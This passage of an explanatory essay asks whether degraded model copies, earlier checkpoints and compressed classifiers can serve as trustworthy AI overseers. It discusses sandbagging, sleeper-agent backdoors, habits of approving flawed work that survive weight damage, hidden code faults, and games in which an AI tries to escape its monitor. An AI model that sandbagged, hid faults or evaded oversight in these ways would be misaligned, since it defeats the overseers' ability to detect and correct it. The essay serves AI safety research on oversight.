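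Unreliability also makes deception harder to keep up. Balesni and colleagues think a model that schemes inconsistently is less of a threat, because the danger is confined to particular deployments. A copy that could plan well only once in a hundred attempts would probably give itself away in some of the others.

The bigger problem is that a good overseer needs some of the same abilities. To notice that a report omits an awkward result, a checker has to understand why someone might want to omit it. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make an AI product more useful, so developers are working to increase them. Damage heavy enough to make a copy trustworthy could easily make it useless as a checker. The same trade-off applies to smaller models and earlier checkpoints, but a developer can at least look for one that learned to check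 work without becoming very capable at everything else.

### What a failed test proves

Tests for missing abilities usually follow a procedure that Balesni and colleagues set out. Researchers list the abilities that could lead to harm and how they depend on one another, write and run tasks for each, and combine the results into an estimate. The procedure can fail if the list leaves something out, the tasks are unrealistic, or the model performs below its best.

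Barrett and colleagues show that even a fairly careful set of tests can leave much in doubt. Their six reviewers spent about four person-months on the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. For each claim, they considered whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked it in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They also found no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging.

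They declined to attach numbers to these judgements because the inputs would be too subjective, but invented numbers can show how damage affects such a test. Suppose a model without the ability fails 95% of the time and a model with it fails 20% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which would raise the probability from 50% to 83%.

Now suppose rounding has ruined the model's ability to follow instructions, as Hong and colleagues suspected of one 3-bit copy. Even a copy that still had the dangerous ability might then fail the test 80% of the time. A failure would raise the odds that the copy lacks the ability by a factor of only 1.19, taking the probability from 50% to 54%. A broken model fails at nearly everything, so its failure on a particular test is weak evidence. Developers could address this by pairing each test with a similar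 one that doesn't require stealth or situational awareness. If the copy passed the harmless version and failed the other, that would be much stronger evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability.

Sandbagging needs a different remedy. Balesni and colleagues describe a proposal to train the model on examples of good performance before testing it, since a model that does well on those examples would have difficulty feigning inability on similar ones. The examples have to come from a source at least as capable as the model and suit the way the model solves problems. For example, a model that solves physics problems best by simulation might score below its true ability after training on algebraic solutions.

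The original is a convenient source of training examples for its degraded copy because it is stronger and probably solves problems in much the same way. But if the original is deliberately underperforming, its examples will be poor too. Training may also repair some of the damage, as it did for Xu and colleagues' pruned models, so the test would measure how well the copy could perform after a little training. That is still the better thing to measure, because a developer would probably have to train the copy for its new job anyway.

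Balesni and colleagues also suggest testing a series of models with steadily increasing general ability. If scores on a dangerous skill rise through the series and then suddenly drop or level off, the stronger model may be sandbagging. The comparison works only if the models differ only in size or computation. Checkpoints from a single training run and some families of smaller models come close to this. Degraded copies don't, because the rounding method changes which abilities suffer most, and abilities can collapse between 4 and 2 bits, so a sudden drop in scores would look normal.

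*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* predicts that any future version of the Gemini case would no longer include the argument from inability. If so, developers will soon be able to trust a model because it is weak only if it is well behind the strongest models. This gives them more reason to make weak models and to be careful about how they do it.

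### Habits that outlast planning

Unlike other weak models, a degraded copy used to be a strong model, and it may still act on something it learned then.

The argument from weakness assumes that a model incapable of scheming won't cause the kinds of harm that scheming would. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, because a person or another AI could train a model to carry out a plan it could never have devised itself. Their example is an experiment, published in 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. A degraded copy could carry out such a plan without any outsider's involvement, because the original model could have devised it.

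Suppose a strong model reasons during training that approving flawed safety research would serve its aims, and the training happens to reward those approvals. After enough repetition, the model might approve such research without repeating the reasoning, as people drive home without thinking about the route. Rounding its weights might then destroy its ability to make the plan but leave the habit. The copy would genuinely fail every test of strategic reasoning.

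It is hard to say how likely this is. Many copies kept refusing dangerous requests after 4-bit rounding, so some trained tendencies clearly survive. But the noise that Tice and colleagues added to models often disrupted deliberate underperformance, even in a model that had acquired it through training. Researchers had instilled all these tendencies by training or instruction. No one appears to have published an experiment in which a model reached a behaviour by planning, was trained until the behaviour became automatic, and then had its weights damaged.

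The natural reply is that clumsy misbehaviour is easier to catch. As part of their case for relying on inability, Balesni and colleagues argue that a model that can't scheme also can't conceal what it does. If it can't tell a test from real use, it can't hold back its bad behaviour during tests, so developers would see that behaviour and could train it away or discard the copy.

This is a good reply if the misbehaviour is conspicuous. It is much weaker for an overseer whose only output is a verdict, because a corrupt approval looks just like an honest mistake, and weak overseers make many of those. Suppose weakness alone makes a copy approve 15% of flawed answers, and a habit raises this to 16%. To detect the difference reliably, a developer would need to run the copy and a comparison model without the habit on about 20,000 flawed answers each. The same overall rise could come from a habit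 that raised the rate from 15% to 65% on a subject making up 2% of the material and had no effect elsewhere. A developer who guessed the subject could detect that habit by testing each model on about a dozen flawed answers from it.

Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with harmful behaviour that a model couldn't have planned. Developers can protect the training data from tampering, show that the model would be too weak to do serious harm even if trained on tampered data, or show that they would detect the behaviour as it happened. Protecting the data wouldn't help against a habit that the original model developed on its own. The other two might, but they require knowing what the copy can do in its particular job, which a low score on a scheming test doesn't show.

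### A version from before the problem

An earlier checkpoint avoids the worst of this, because weights saved in March can't contain a habit the model learned in June. If the worrying tendencies come from reinforcement learning late in training, a developer can use a checkpoint from just before that stage. This takes almost no extra work if the developer kept the file.

An earlier checkpoint isn't necessarily a trustworthy overseer. Like the checkpoints that Prasanna and colleagues propose as students, it may already be capable enough to fool an audit. It was also trained on a great deal of human writing about deception, which it could imitate without planning anything. And if it was saved before the model learned to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, the developer has to train it further before it can oversee anything.

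| | Degraded copy | Independently trained smaller model | Earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the abilities are missing | Damage to weights that once supported them | The model never learned them | The model hadn't learned them yet |
| What could restore them | Possibly a little training | Much more training, if anything | The rest of the original's training |
| Habits from the finished original | Possible | None, unless it learned from the original's outputs | None |
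| Main difficulty in testing | It may fail for unrelated reasons | It may lack experience with the format of the test | It may not follow instructions yet |

The degraded copy is the least trustworthy of the three, but a developer can make one at any time, even if only the original's finished weights were published.

Researchers have begun to use earlier checkpoints to train models, though not as judges. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), by Feng and colleagues, compares a weak model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. If the training raised the weak model's probability for a word from 10% to 20%, a stronger student learns to favour that word too. The weak model can be worse than the student, because the student learns from the change rather than from the weak model's answers. Nobody seems to have examined whether earlier checkpoints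 have safer dispositions than finished models.

### Trust along a chain

Weakness can justify trust only on the lower rungs of an oversight ladder. An intermediate overseer near the top may be capable enough to scheme, and people would then have to trust it because the model below had checked it. Engels estimated how well such a chain would work by having language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it:

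- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and the other decides whether the program contains one.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out.

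The study gives each model Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a side rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance. Every model has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and two task-specific ratings for each game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent.

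A model's task-specific rating plotted against its general ability is a rising straight line with flat ends. Below a certain general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and above another level, more ability makes no difference. The slope in between shows how much a gain in general ability improves play. In Debate, the judges improved with general ability and the debaters didn't, which favours oversight. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster than the overseers, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot.

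In a chain, each opponent that loses becomes the overseer in the next game, and the final opponent is the target, the strongest model. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Shorter steps are easier, but the chain then needs more of them.

For example, suppose the target's general rating is 1,000 points above the first overseer's. Suppose overseers have a 500-point advantage over opponents with the same general rating, and both task-specific ratings rise one point for each point of general rating. If the first overseer oversees the target directly, it is 500 points behind. With five equal steps, each opponent's general rating is 200 points above its overseer's, so the overseer is 300 points ahead at every step.

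| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −500 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 167 | 72% | 38% |
| 5 | 300 | 85% | 44% |
| 10 | 400 | 91% | 39% |

Five steps is best in this example, and the chain helps only because overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Engels proved that, with the same slopes, a single step is best if overseers have no advantage at equal general ability, and more steps only add chances to fail.

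The estimated chances of success in the real games are low. With a target 400 general points above the first overseer and the best number of steps for each game, they were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even the Debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would achieve by choosing at random.

These numbers come from simple games and from 14 models that were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The models deceived because they were instructed to. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but Engels notes that real steps may not be. A ladder of copies of one model would probably have this problem, because a mistake that one copy inherited could get past the others too.

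### When a copy checks worse than expected

A developer who adds a degraded copy to such a chain has to estimate how well the copy can check. Predicting this from the copy's general ability, using a line fitted to ordinary models, may be unreliable. The study included no degraded copies, and damage can change how checking ability relates to general ability.

Small errors in this estimate matter a great deal. An overseer with a 200-point advantage wins 76% of its contests and 44% of three in a row. With a 100-point advantage, it wins 64% and only 26% of three in a row. The chance of overall success depends on how many rungs the developer has misjudged:

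| Actual leads in a three-step chain | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200 | 44% |
| 200, 200, 100 | 37% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 31% |
| 100, 100, 100 | 26% |

A single misjudged copy can affect two steps, because each intermediate model is the opponent in one step and the overseer in the next. If a copy is 100 points better at evading oversight than its general rating suggests, and 100 points worse at overseeing, both steps become harder for the overseer and the chain's chance of success falls from 44% to 31%.

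Some evidence suggests that damage affects checking more than it affects reasoning on average. Wu and colleagues sorted the text of 64 solutions that Qwen3-4B wrote to mathematics problems by function, such as planning, calculating or verifying. They then measured how much of the training signal, which came from the contrast between the original model and its damaged copies, fell on each kind of text. Verification made up 8.1% of the text but received about 11% of the signal, and exploring possible approaches made up 14.8% but received about 22%. So the copies seem to have differed from the original more than usual where it was checking its work. This result doesn't measure how well a copy can check someone else's work, but it is a reason not to assume that checking declines at the same rate as other abilities.

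A direct measurement would take fairly few contests, since roughly a hundred are enough to tell an overseer that wins 64% of the time from one that wins 76%. The 50 games per pair that Engels ran for Wargames would leave an uncertainty of about 12 points either way, as large as the difference. The result would apply only to opponents like those in the test, though, and a copy may do much worse against its own original than against an unrelated model of the same strength.

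### Degraded models already in use

The method of Wu and colleagues comes closest to having a degraded copy supervise its original, but it uses the copy as a bad example. Suppose the original gives two possible next words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the copy gives them 30% and 70%. With the study's default settings, training raises the original's probability for the first word from 60% to about 74%.

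Training the original to move away from its degraded copy improved its score in 21 of 25 cases with rounded copies and 23 of 25 with pruned ones, across five models and five benchmarks. The damage seems to carry information, because the original didn't improve when Wu and colleagues made the contrast by just making its probabilities less confident. But the method doesn't require trusting the copy, since the original is trained against it. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* similarly uses a weak teacher as a contrast, alongside a stronger teacher that the student imitates.

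Companies do rely on compressed models as safety classifiers, which screen requests to a chatbot and its replies. In 2024, Meta released Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a classifier small enough to run on a phone. To make it, Meta removed some layers of a one-billion-parameter classifier, narrowed others, cut down the part of the network that produces words, and stored the weights in 4 bits. The compressed classifier scored higher than the original on a standard measure of accuracy in English and in five of eight other languages.

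IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* describes a similar product, made by repeatedly pruning and retraining an 8-billion-parameter classifier until about 30% of the parameters were gone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the pruned model scores 0.97 at recognizing replies that go along with a harmful request, but averages only 0.79 at spotting faulty calls to software tools. The second task is closer to what an overseer of AI agents would have to do.

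These classifiers are easier to trust than a general-purpose overseer because they can do so little. IBM warns against using its model for anything except yes-or-no scoring. Balesni and colleagues similarly point out that even a model with superhuman powers of persuasion couldn't use them as a classifier that has no space to write. But a classifier with restricted output can still approve something it should have flagged, which is the failure that matters most in an overseer.

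Meta's next classifier, Llama Guard 4, comes closest to a copy that monitors its own original. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a model that contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each word to only some of them. Meta deleted all the experts that the model chooses between, then trained what was left to classify text and images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says the classifier is designed to work with the Llama 4 models, including Scout, so it can screen the inputs and outputs of the model it was made from.

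It is still not strictly a degraded copy, because later training changed it so much. It is also partly an earlier checkpoint. Meta cut it from the pretrained version of Scout, before the training that turned Scout into an assistant, so it can't have inherited habits Scout learned in that training. A developer who wanted a safer overseer from the same family could also cut the model down before assistant training. But a classifier that looks for known categories of harmful content has a much narrower job than an intermediate overseer, which has to judge work that is difficult for it. No published work appears to have built an oversight ladder from degraded copies.
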